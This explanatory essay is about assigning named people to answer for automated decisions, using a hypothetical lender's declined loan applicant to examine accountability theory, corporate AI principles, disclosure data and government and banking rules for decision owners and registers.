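# Named human accountability for automated decisions

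## What does it mean for a named person to answer for an automated decision?

Named human accountability for automated decisions means that an organisation that lets software make decisions also names the person who must answer for the results. The software can be a short list of rules or a statistical model trained on past cases. Lenders use it to grant and refuse credit, public agencies to award benefits, hospitals to choose treatments and employers to sift job applications. These are consequential decisions, meaning that they materially affect someone's money, work, health, liberty or legal position. Most of the useful concepts come from political scientists and moral philosophers, who were arguing about who answers for the acts of large organisations long before machine learning.

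Contesting a decision was already difficult, and software makes it harder. People can ask a clerk why they were turned down. A post on the Blog of the APA (2023) points out that someone turned down by a program cannot challenge the program and may not know whom to petition instead.

A hypothetical lender receives 2,000 loan applications a day. A model approves 1,400 of them without review and proposes to decline the other 600, but no decline takes effect until one of five reviewers signs it. Each reviewer has 120 files, or one every four minutes across an eight-hour day with no breaks. One of the 600 applications comes from a nurse who works for two hospitals and could comfortably repay the loan. The model proposes a decline, a reviewer signs it, and the nurse gets a rejection letter. The reviewer is usually a poor choice of person to answer for such a decision, even though the reviewer's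 name is on the file.

### An actor, a forum and the possibility of consequences

Much recent writing on accountability for algorithms starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials were accountable at all, and found the word "accountability" too vague for that. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

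The actor owes the forum an explanation, so a firm that publishes whatever account suits it has not yet met that obligation. The forum must also be able to ask questions, so a page of statistics about the model is not enough. Open information helps a forum do its work, but it does not by itself make anyone answer the forum's questions.

Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes answering to someone from merely giving them information. He writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without having the power to punish, and because forums sometimes give rewards. The consequence may be a fine, a resignation, or just the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television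 cameras. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this point to AI. They argue that a written record of who decided makes that person answerable, but that "the name is decoration" if nothing can follow from the record.

Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. A manager who gives orders or sets a budget controls the staff without anyone having to justify anything. Accountability comes mostly after the event, though people who expect questions later may well act differently beforehand. In another article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism. The mechanism is easier to check than a lender's claim to the virtue, because one can look for the actor, the forum and what the forum can do.

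Several forums can review the same declined application by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the lender broke the law, an ombudsman whether it treated the nurse fairly, and the lender's own board perhaps whether such complaints are becoming expensive.

A model cannot answer for a decision in a person's place. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (Rigley, 2022) summarises an argument by the philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs that a machine, asked why it did something, could at best give the causal history of its output, which is different from a justification. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but intends nothing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022)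 applies this comparison to machine learning.

### Cause, blame and liability

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean that someone caused a thing, deserves blame for it, is liable for it, or must explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating responsibility as only liability, since that leaves out answerability. A person can be responsible in one of these four senses without being responsible in the others, which matters in the nurse's case.

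By the usual test, a person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without something that person did or failed to do. Knowing who caused an outcome is very little help in deciding who is to blame. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who study how people assign responsibility, mention a marksman who shoots and kills someone. People may judge the shot reasonable if the victim would otherwise have endangered the lives of the marksman's colleagues, even though nobody doubts that the shot caused the death.

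Blame requires fault as well as causation, but a person can be at fault and never have to answer for it. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report in 2004, but it deliberately declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, understands the political calculation but still thinks the omission was harmful, because an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers.

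Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It can exist without blame, and it need not fall on any individual. Bovens observes that courts and regulators often deal directly with the organisation, which saves them from working out which official did what. The lender could pay the nurse damages this way without any employee explaining anything. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on medical AI, defends a scheme in which an injured patient can receive money even without proof that anyone erred.

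A person can be accountable for something they did not cause and are not to blame for. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake by a civil servant the minister has never met. The named owner of an automated system is in roughly the same position. The organisation names the owner in advance so that somebody has to explain a mistake, whoever made it.

### The problem of many hands

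In a large organisation, there is often no single person who made a decision and can be asked about it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this its current name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. The problem gets worse over time, because committee members leave before anyone can see how their rules worked out. The organisation's conduct then becomes what Bovens calls an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

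Nissenbaum identified the problem in computing in the mid-1990s. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it. First, companies produce software in settings where no one person is responsible for all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, some of which come from other firms. Third, the finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or somewhere between the hardware and the code.

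Machine learning adds people at every stage. At the lender, somebody chose the past loans from which the model learned. Somebody else decided that it should predict, say, a missed payment within a year, which is not quite the same as whether a customer can afford the loan. A third group trained dozens of versions and kept the one that scored best on a measure they had picked, and a fourth now monitors the model in use. Part of the model may have come ready-made from a company that did not design it for lending. A bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage. Cooper and colleagues describe tracing such harms to their source as a technical challenge that people can meet. But the nurse cannot trace them from outside, and an ombudsman would struggle to.

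Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which is convenient but leaves out every individual. It can hold the chief responsible for everybody, as parliaments do with ministers. It can treat each member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair. His example is the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where the director ordered secret accounts, the head of the financial department condoned them, and an ordinary statistician only processed data. Finally, it can judge each person by their actual contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach, though it takes the most work.

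Thompson also holds individuals responsible. He rejects the excuse "If I hadn't signed it, one of the others would have," which any of the lender's five reviewers might offer. The claim may be true, but the other four could say the same, and if the excuse worked for all of them, nobody would be responsible for the decision. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had there been no other act sufficient to produce that outcome.

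Even so, he concedes that the method has limits. After a great organisational failure, the sum of every individual's fault still looks small beside the damage. He therefore proposes looking to the future instead of the past, by appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, where it is likely to do harm. If they neglect that duty, everyone will know whom to blame, however many hands were involved in the disaster itself. He admits the irony that this creates more hands. He also insists that adding the duty to an existing job is not enough, because the overseers need both independence and knowledge. These are hard to combine, since the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it.

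Heinrichs would object that no single human can reasonably answer for everything an AI system brings about. That is a good objection to making one executive at a lender answerable for everything from data entry to the final letter. It is much weaker when different people answer for different parts, as Heinrichs recommends. On his view, a data scientist might be accountable for a bias in the model but not for the whole output. Some philosophers go further than Heinrichs and speak of a responsibility gap, in which no human can fairly answer for what a machine has done.

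### Policy owner, decision owner and reviewer

For a lender, three roles matter most. The policy owner is the named person who approves the rule for a class of decisions and can change it. A decision class is a group of similar decisions that one rule or model governs, such as all declines of personal loans. The decision owner is the named person who answers for the results of that class and can restrict or stop the system that produces them. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that this be an identifiable person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title. The reviewer checks or signs individual decisions that the system proposes.

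Real organisations use other titles and divide responsibilities differently. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for software that helps to organise care, has a designated approver for individual consequential actions, a service owner for deadlines and unresolved cases, and a model owner who validates the model against its permitted use. It adds a data steward for the quality of the sources. The approver resembles the lender's reviewer. The decision owner's job is split between the service owner and the model owner, so an organisation using this arrangement has to make sure that one of them can stop the system.

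The person who answers the nurse's phone call need not be any of these people. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI at work, staff described automated underwriting, in which software decides on an application and an employee tells the customer. The system had authority over the decision, but the employees still had to explain it. They had not made the decision and could not change it, so a customer who heard their explanation had not yet reached anyone accountable for it.

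In the case of the nurse's letter, suppose the lender's rule counts income from only one employer. The model applied the rule correctly, and the reviewer signed a decline that complied with policy. The policy owner has to explain why the lender uses a rule that treats people with two jobs as if they had one.

Suppose instead that the rule counts both salaries, but the model has left out the smaller one since a software update in March. Several hundred people have received the same letter, complaints are up, and the model is still running. The decision owner should explain this, because a reviewer with 120 unrelated files a day had little chance of seeing the pattern, while the decision owner could have asked for the monthly totals.

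Or suppose the rule is fine and the model usually is too, but the model misread one document, and the payslip from the second hospital was on the reviewer's screen. Here the reviewer does owe an account. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong, may well have played a part. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithms in hiring, quotes a definition from earlier research that covers both commission errors, in which people act on a wrong instruction, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. If the reviewer had four minutes for the file, whoever set the workload owes part of the explanation. Otherwise the reviewer may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

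The policy owner should be able to say why the model's error rate was acceptable and what the lender does for the people it wrongly declines. If the model is right about 95 of every 100 declines it proposes, it wrongly proposes to decline 30 people a day, before the reviewers catch any. No one chose the nurse to be among the 30, but somebody approved a process that was going to produce those errors. The lender might say that nobody did anything wrong because every model makes some mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues treat this as a modern version of an old excuse, the unavoidable "bug".

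"Nobody told me" is the other likely defence, and sometimes it will be true. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes authority, which is permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, which is the obligation to account for that commitment. It describes how an executive can have both and still lack the grounds for the decision. For example, an analyst might note that the model does badly on people with two employers. The summary shortens the note, the briefing omits it, and the policy owner approves a recommendation that doesn't mention the problem. Each step may look competent. Hill's argument is conceptual, and he has not measured how often this happens. Thompson's older test still seems the right one. Under that test, ignorance excuses an official unless it was deliberate or negligent, and an executive who should have known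 that mistakes of this kind were probable cannot plead surprise when one occurs. I think most forums would say that a policy owner who never asked where the model performs worst fails that test.

The 1,400 approvals have no reviewer. If the model approves a loan that the borrower cannot afford to repay, only the policy owner and the decision owner can answer for it, and a lender that relied solely on reviewers' signatures for accountability would have nobody to name.

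## Why does a statement of values not show who is responsible?

Companies that build AI often publish principles for it. Most are value statements, which name no person, decision or consequence. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (De Laat, 2021) found 19 AI companies with explicit principles of their own. All 19 mention fairness or something close to it, and 13 mention responsibility or accountability. Google and Telefónica are among the few with a principle that de Laat words as "humans in control of AI".

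Suppose the lender in the nurse's case adopts those words. They meet no part of Bovens's definition of accountability. "Humans" could mean the reviewer who signed her letter, the head of lending, or an engineer with access to the server, and none of them owes anyone an explanation. The lender has also named no forum, so there is nobody to question them, judge them, or impose consequences.

The principle of human control is also very hard to break. A reviewer signed the nurse's decline, so a human was in control of that decision. Nobody looked at the 1,400 approvals, but perhaps a human was in control of those too, because somebody could have switched the model off. A lender that lists "accountability" instead still hasn't said who is accountable or to whom.

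New York City went further than most companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, the city's action plan of October 2023 promised accountability, fairness and transparency, and created the post of algorithm management and policy officer to oversee them. By early 2024, reporters had found that a city chatbot was giving small-business owners wrong information about labour law and licences, and sometimes advice that could lead them to break the rules. A business owner who had followed that advice would have needed to know whether the new officer was accountable for the chatbot and could switch it off, which the job title alone does not show.

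### Abstract words and nobody to interpret them

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported that at least 84 public-private initiatives had issued high-level statements on AI. The statements seemed to have converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice). Mittelstadt doubts that the resemblance is worth much. As de Laat summarizes the argument, AI developers lack the common values, professional norms of good practice, tools for turning principles into practice, and mechanisms of accountability that doctors have.

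The nurse's case shows that a principle of fairness can support opposite conclusions. The lender's policy owner could call it fair to count income from only one employer because every applicant faces the same rule, while the nurse could call it unfair because the rule makes her look poorer than she is. Both are using the word properly. Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that a company can exploit this looseness by defining such terms to fit product decisions it has already made. An adviser who had seen this happen told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that "companies define principles based on what they're already doing."

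Abstraction is only part of the problem. An organisation can settle a dispute with a vague principle if it has appointed someone to interpret that principle. Judges settle cases every day using equally abstract words in constitutions. The principles of medical ethics are no more precise than those for AI, but a medical board can decide what they require of a particular doctor and end that doctor's career. At the lender, nobody has the job of deciding whether the nurse or the policy owner is right about fairness.

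### Policy on paper, power elsewhere

Organisational researchers call the separation of formal policy from daily work "decoupling". It can happen without bad faith. The lender's board might sincerely resolve that people will make the final decision on every decline, while the operations department, which never discussed the resolution, gives each reviewer 120 files a day.

The decoupling of policy from practice predates AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of ethics programmes at companies on the 1994 Fortune 1000 list. Most had adopted the low-cost parts, such as codes and policies, but they differed widely in how far they put them into practice. Bughin's *Doing versus Saying* (2024) found a similar pattern for AI, with only a small minority of the large global firms studied carrying out responsible AI extensively. Bughin also reports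 that social pressure leads firms to design principles more than to implement them, while competitive pressure has the opposite effect.

In 2022 a coalition of investors began asking technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Of the 44 companies it asked, 19 did so for the first time within a year and a half. *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025) reports that some of the companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or hastened their decision. Since 2024 the investors have also asked how companies carry out the principles and who oversees the work, but the Alliance reports that these details "remain elusive".

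An organisation can also make someone responsible without giving them the power to act. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, based on interviews with more than 20 AI leaders, ethics officers and senior executives, reports that few companies define who must build the principles into daily work, and fewer still establish how that person should do it. A financial executive said that "no one is really accountable" for fixing biases in historical data. Even teams that could call on specialists in bias often lacked the leverage to slow or stop a project. One practitioner said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model." Interviews on this scale can't show how common the problem is, but they show how it arises.

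In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review its projects against its AI principles. Munn points out that the council would have had no power to veto or halt a project. A project could have gone ahead even if the council had concluded that it breached a principle.

The people best placed to notice a fault may not know what their employer has promised. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of them in AI development roles. Product managers and requirements analysts generally reported knowing the principles of AI ethics better than software testers and security staff, except for those on data protection and privacy. The respondents rated their own knowledge, so the comparison is rough. A tester at the lender might be the first to see that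 the model has stopped counting second salaries, without knowing that this concerns a public commitment.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

The absence of a responsible person might matter less if engineers made better choices after reading a statement of values. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether they do, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer.

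The researchers told about half of the participants that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. All participants then considered 11 situations, most based on dilemmas programmers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

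The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleaner during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 said they would write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not have it. The researchers also tracked the students' visits to the web page with the code, and the result was the same without the students who had barely looked at it.

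Participants in the experiment answered a questionnaire about an imaginary company, and nobody watched them work, so Munn goes too far in citing it as showing that developers did not change how they worked. The experiment could also have missed small effects. By a rough calculation, groups of about 50 people would reliably reveal only a shift of nearly 30 percentage points in a two-way choice. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a one-line value statement. Earlier research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

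When the researchers asked afterwards whether the students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Perhaps students who follow the news are more careful anyway, or perhaps a case in which a company paid billions is easier to act on than a principle. Nobody had to justify their choice, so the experiment cannot show whether a code works better when someone enforces it.

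### How many companies say who is responsible

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, though its sample skews toward large companies.

| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
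| An ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Companies report board oversight more than twice as often as they report being able to identify who is responsible for a system's ethical impacts. Even among the 836 companies that report some kind of impact assessment for AI, only 28.7% also report a policy on human oversight. The rest have told the public that they look for possible harms, but not that anyone is assigned to intervene.

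These figures measure disclosure, and practice may be better. A language model read the companies' public documents and recorded an answer only where the evidence was explicit. A company that keeps an internal list of owners but never mentions it in public therefore counts the same as one with no owners. Analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. But the 15.4% may overstate how often companies name a person, since the responsible party could be an "organisation", and a department or a supplier might qualify.

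Figures from the World Benchmarking Alliance show the same gap among 200 influential technology companies. The number with public AI principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. The number with a formal governance structure for AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. Even if all 41 also had principles, at least 30 companies had published principles without any visible body to oversee them, and having a committee does not by itself identify a responsible person.

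The Alliance's investors are a forum of a kind, because they question companies and can judge the replies, but they can't compel an answer. Of 76 companies they approached between 2022 and 2025, 52 responded in some way and 24 did not respond. The Alliance found the largest American cloud companies especially hard to draw into dialogue.

### What public principles are good for

Public principles still have some value, because a company can get into legal trouble for publishing untrue claims about itself. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. This works best for claims specific enough to disprove. A regulator would struggle to prove that humans were not "in control" at the lender. But if the lender had promised that a trained employee would read every file before declining a loan, the regulator could ask for the files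 and the time each reviewer spent on them.

Principles can also help employees who want to object. McNamara and colleagues, whose own experiment found no effect, note that a code gives staff a reason to refuse an unethical task and a way to think about a problem before it comes up. A reviewer who tells a manager that a practice breaches the company's published principle is in a stronger position than one who merely dislikes it, though probably not much stronger if the manager decides what the principle means.

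No set of rules covers everything. The lender's model might start declining people who apply after midnight. No one thought to write a rule against that, but a reviewer could still object that it is unfair. The preamble to ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* makes a similar case for aspirations. It says that details without aspirations can become legalistic, but also that "without the details, the aspirations can become high sounding but empty".

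De Laat looked at 24 companies that had committed to AI principles, either on their own or through an industry partnership. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by developing and releasing software tools, and he thinks they are not guilty of "ethics washing". But tools still need someone whose job is to use them. A data scientist at a financial institution told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that they and their colleagues did not use a free toolkit for checking fairness because it came with no guidance on when or how to use it.

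Munn goes further and would abandon principles altogether, arguing that they are dangerous as well as useless because they divert money and effort from better work such as auditing. That seems too strong. Munn would need to show that companies would otherwise have put those resources into audits, and they might well not have used them at all. The investors' experience suggests that a published principle can at least be a starting point for harder questions.

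### A commitment that could be found broken

The lender could keep its principle for unforeseen cases and add something like this:

> Ruth Hanley, head of personal lending, answers for every personal loan that we decline on our model's recommendation. Each month our auditors recheck 200 of these declines. If they find more than ten wrong, or if 20 customers complain in one month for the same reason, she will stop using the model for declines within one working day, without needing anyone's permission. She must explain to the board's risk committee what she did or failed to do. The committee will question her in person and publish its conclusions, and it can cut her bonus or remove her from the post.

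Hanley is invented, but an outsider with the right records could check every clause of the commitment. If the twentieth complaint about a missing second salary arrives on a Monday and the model is still proposing declines on Thursday, she has broken the commitment, and no one needs to debate the meaning of "control" to establish that. The committee has broken its part if it never called her in.

The trigger needs the most thought. The model proposes about 13,200 declines in a month of 22 working days. If 300 of them are wrong because a software update has dropped second salaries, a random sample of 200 will contain only four or five such cases, and the auditors may well find fewer than their limit of ten. The overall error rate can look good even when every error falls on one small group, so the lender also needs to count complaints that share a cause. The lender could still cheat by setting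 both thresholds too high ever to be reached, but the public could at least see the thresholds and object.

Hanley's commitment would not help the nurse if the model were working correctly but the rule itself counted only one employer's income. Reviewers working without the model would apply the same rule and send the same letter. To cover that case, the lender needs a similar commitment from the policy owner, who can change the rule. It also needs an up-to-date register of who holds each post, because people change jobs. The 1,400 daily approvals need a different trigger. Few customers complain about getting a loan, so the lender would have to watch for missed payments.

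## How do organisations attach a name to a policy and to a class of decisions?

Ruth Hanley's commitment covers one class of decisions at one lender. A large organisation may have dozens of classes and needs a way to assign a named person to each. It lists its systems, groups their decisions into classes, and gives each class one decision owner. It writes down what the owner may change, spend and stop, and limits what the owner may delegate. It also appoints a deputy and records the handover whenever an owner leaves. Governments and standards bodies have published rules for parts of this procedure, which cover lists and job titles fairly well but the owner's powers in much less detail.

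### Listing the systems and grouping their decisions

A list of AI systems leaves out some of the rules that decide cases. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which US federal agencies follow, excludes from its definition of AI any system whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. The lender's practice of counting income from one employer is such a rule. An inventory based on that definition would include the lender's model but omit the rule, although either could have produced the nurse's letter.

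Canada's rules cover automated decisions more broadly but omit many older systems. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they apply to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only after a significant modification. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt. Older systems probably need an owner more than new ones do, because their designers are more likely to have left.

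For anything that counts as AI, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) is a good model. Agencies must list AI inside other software and AI from outside suppliers. When unsure whether to list a system, they should include it. They can group together routine uses, such as transcribing meetings, when reporting them.

The lender then sorts the systems' outputs into decision classes. A class should contain decisions that do similar harm when they are wrong, take similar effort to reverse, and arrive in similar numbers, because the owner has to watch for different things when these differ. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* similarly assigns a project to one of four impact levels, based on factors that include the decision's duration and reversibility, and the level determines the safeguards.

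One model can produce several classes of decision. The lender's model both approves and declines loans, but a wrong approval leaves someone with a debt that may not go bad for months, while an applicant learns of a wrong decline in the next post. Suppose the lender also issues credit cards, and a second system freezes accounts when it detects possible fraud. Staff can lift a freeze in minutes, but a customer whose rent payment failed may feel the effects for much longer. A third system cuts the credit limits on thousands of cards in a single night, four times a year. Each cut is easy to reverse, but they all take effect before the first customer complains. The lender needs a separate owner for each use, which is one of two options that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets AI policy for federal bodies, gives agencies for a product with several uses. The other is to treat the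 product as one complex case at the highest level of risk.

Someone should check how decisions are grouped, since it is tempting to put a decision in a class with fewer safeguards. M-25-21 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as rights, safety or access to credit. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies and reports that the Department of Energy changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from high-impact to not high-impact, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with a records system. Some of these changes were probably right, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. The lender should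 still require a written reason, from someone other than the owner, before it moves a class to a category with fewer safeguards.

A reviewer's signature is a poor reason to treat a decision as the reviewer's own. The US government's personnel office (OPM) states in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) that an AI output can be the principal basis for a decision even if an official formally approves the result. It also says agencies should treat a use as high-impact where officials ratify outputs without independently reviewing the record. By that test, the lender should treat its declines as the model's decisions unless a reviewer can independently review a file in four minutes.

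### One owner with written powers

The owner should normally be the person who already answers for the results of that part of the business. OMB encourages agencies to let the official who is accountable for a programme's outcome also accept the risk of using AI in it. That official may want the system badly enough to overlook its faults, so OMB calls for an independent reviewer from within the agency who took no part in development and whose comments must reach the official. In a British bank, some owners may also be senior managers whom financial regulators can hold personally answerable.

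The *Standard for accountability* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) recommends that agencies consider splitting ownership of a use case between business and technology roles. The DTA itself has made a system owner and an executive sponsor jointly responsible for safe use. This can make sense, since a head of lending may not understand a software update and an engineer may not know what makes a loan affordable. But when something goes wrong, each can say that the other should have acted. The lender can use both people's knowledge by requiring an engineer to tell Hanley about every update, while she alone answers for the declines.

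Her written powers should state what she may change and what she may spend. She can send more files to reviewers or ask for a second check on applicants with two jobs, but she can't alter the income rule, which belongs to the policy owner. If she stops the model, reviewers have to assess all 600 of the day's files from the original documents. At half an hour each, that takes 300 hours a day, so the lender would need about 38 reviewers, and it has five. Her right to stop the model is of little use without money for the other 33 or permission to take fewer applications. She can stop the model alone, but restarting it should need the risk committee's agreement, because by then she will be under pressure to clear the backlog.

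Hanley should keep some of these powers herself. Under M-25-21, for example, only an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard for a high-impact system, and the officer cannot delegate that decision to anyone lower down. The officer must also give written reasons, recertify the waiver every year, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The Australian standard is looser, allowing use-case owners to delegate any of their actions to "other suitable staff". Hanley could reasonably ask an analyst to prepare the monthly figures, but she should have to read them herself and answer the committee's questions in person.

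Her deputy needs the same power to stop the model, and the register should state when that power passes to the deputy. If the twentieth complaint arrives while she is on holiday, the lender must still act within one working day. For fraud freezes, the lender needs a deputy even at three in the morning, so it needs a dated rota with a name for every shift.

Public rules are least detailed on handover. US agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when the Chief AI Officer changes or the post falls vacant, and Australian agencies must notify the Digital Transformation Agency when the officials accountable for AI policy change. These notices keep a list current, but they don't require the outgoing official to tell a successor what is wrong with the system. Hanley's handover note should therefore list the known faults, unresolved complaints and any exceptions she has granted. She and her successor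 should both sign and date it, so that a forum looking into the March update knows whom to question.

### The lender's register

The finished register might look like this. The names, thresholds and the figures for cards are invented, like the lender.

| Decision class | Volume | Harm if wrong | Decision owner and deputy | May do without permission | Must act when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 1,400 a day | A debt the borrower can't repay, which may take months to show | Peter Lindley, head of credit risk; Ann Soames | Send approvals to reviewers; lower the largest loan the model may approve | More than 3% of a month's new borrowers miss their first payment |
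| Decline | 600 a day | No loan for someone who could repay it; the lender can reconsider within days | Ruth Hanley, head of personal lending; Mark Dyer | Stop using the model for declines; hire up to 33 temporary reviewers | Auditors find more than 10 errors in 200 files, or 20 customers make the same complaint in a month |
| Fraud freeze | About 40 a day, at any hour | No access to money; staff can lift the freeze in minutes but can't undo a missed rent payment | Colin Mayhew, head of fraud; the duty manager on the rota | Lift any freeze; switch off a detection rule | More than 10 of a day's freezes prove mistaken |
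| Credit-limit cut | About 9,000 in one night, each quarter | Card payments fail; the lender can restore a limit the same day | Joan Tierney, head of cards; Neil Sharma | Cancel a run; restore limits | More than 3 errors turn up in 100 proposed cuts, before the run |

Mayhew can't approve each freeze in advance, since a thief would have emptied the account by then. In M-25-21, OMB accepts that a safety mechanism may have to act immediately but still expects the agency to settle who oversees it. Mayhew therefore exercises control mostly by lifting mistaken freezes quickly and switching off the rules that cause them. But limit cuts aren't urgent, so Tierney can examine a sample beforehand and cancel the run. Her threshold still allows many errors. If 3% of the cuts are wrong, 270 customers suffer, and the risk committee should decide beforehand whether it could defend that number.

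Lindley and Hanley depend on the same model. If the policy owner lowers the score an applicant needs, some people move from her class into his, so neither Lindley nor Hanley should be able to change that score alone. A fault that affects one class may also affect the other, so whoever stops the model should have to tell the other owner the same day. A fuller register would name the policy owner in each row and give the date each owner took over. It would also keep old entries, because complaints often concern decisions made under an earlier owner.

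### Responsibility charts, model owners and standards

Many organisations already have something that looks like this register. The most common is a responsibility chart, or RACI chart, which lists tasks down one side and people across the top. Each cell shows whether a person is responsible for doing the task, accountable for it, consulted about it or informed of it. By the usual convention, each task has exactly one accountable person. The chart helps expose tasks that nobody is in charge of, and tasks that several people each thought they were in charge of.

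It does not usually record whether the accountable person has the money or authority to act, or which forum can question them. It also divides the work into tasks, so the lender could have one person accountable for retraining the model, another for testing it and a third for installing updates, and still have nobody accountable for the declines.

A chart made for a development project can also be out of date once the system is in use. Miller, in *Simultaneous pursuit of accountability for regulatory compliance, financial benefits, and societal impacts*, defines an AI project as a temporary organisation that develops a system before it goes into use. The nurse applied after the lender's model had gone into use, so the people on the project chart might all have moved to other work. Miller also analysed survey answers from 164 people with experience of AI projects, using a matrix of 11 kinds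 of accountability, including privacy, product quality and compliance. What people were accountable for varied with their role in the project and the scope of the system.

Banks have had a more lasting role, the model owner. From 2011, US supervisors' guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, gave model owners ultimate accountability for a model's use and performance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April as SR 26-2, replaced it and does not use the term "model owner". Banks are instead to identify the "individual(s) responsible for key activities" from development through validation to monitoring. That could mean one person for all stages or a different person for each.

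Supervisors will also not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against breaches of the law and unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank regulator, also withdraws 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. A bank can keep its model owners, but a model owner answers for a model, and the lender's model feeds two decision classes. The one-employer rule would probably have no model owner, because the Federal Reserve's definition of a model excludes simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

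The most useful idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to get it fixed. Thompson asked for expertise and independence in his overseers. The lender could appoint someone to challenge Hanley in this way and send that person's written objections to the risk committee with her replies.

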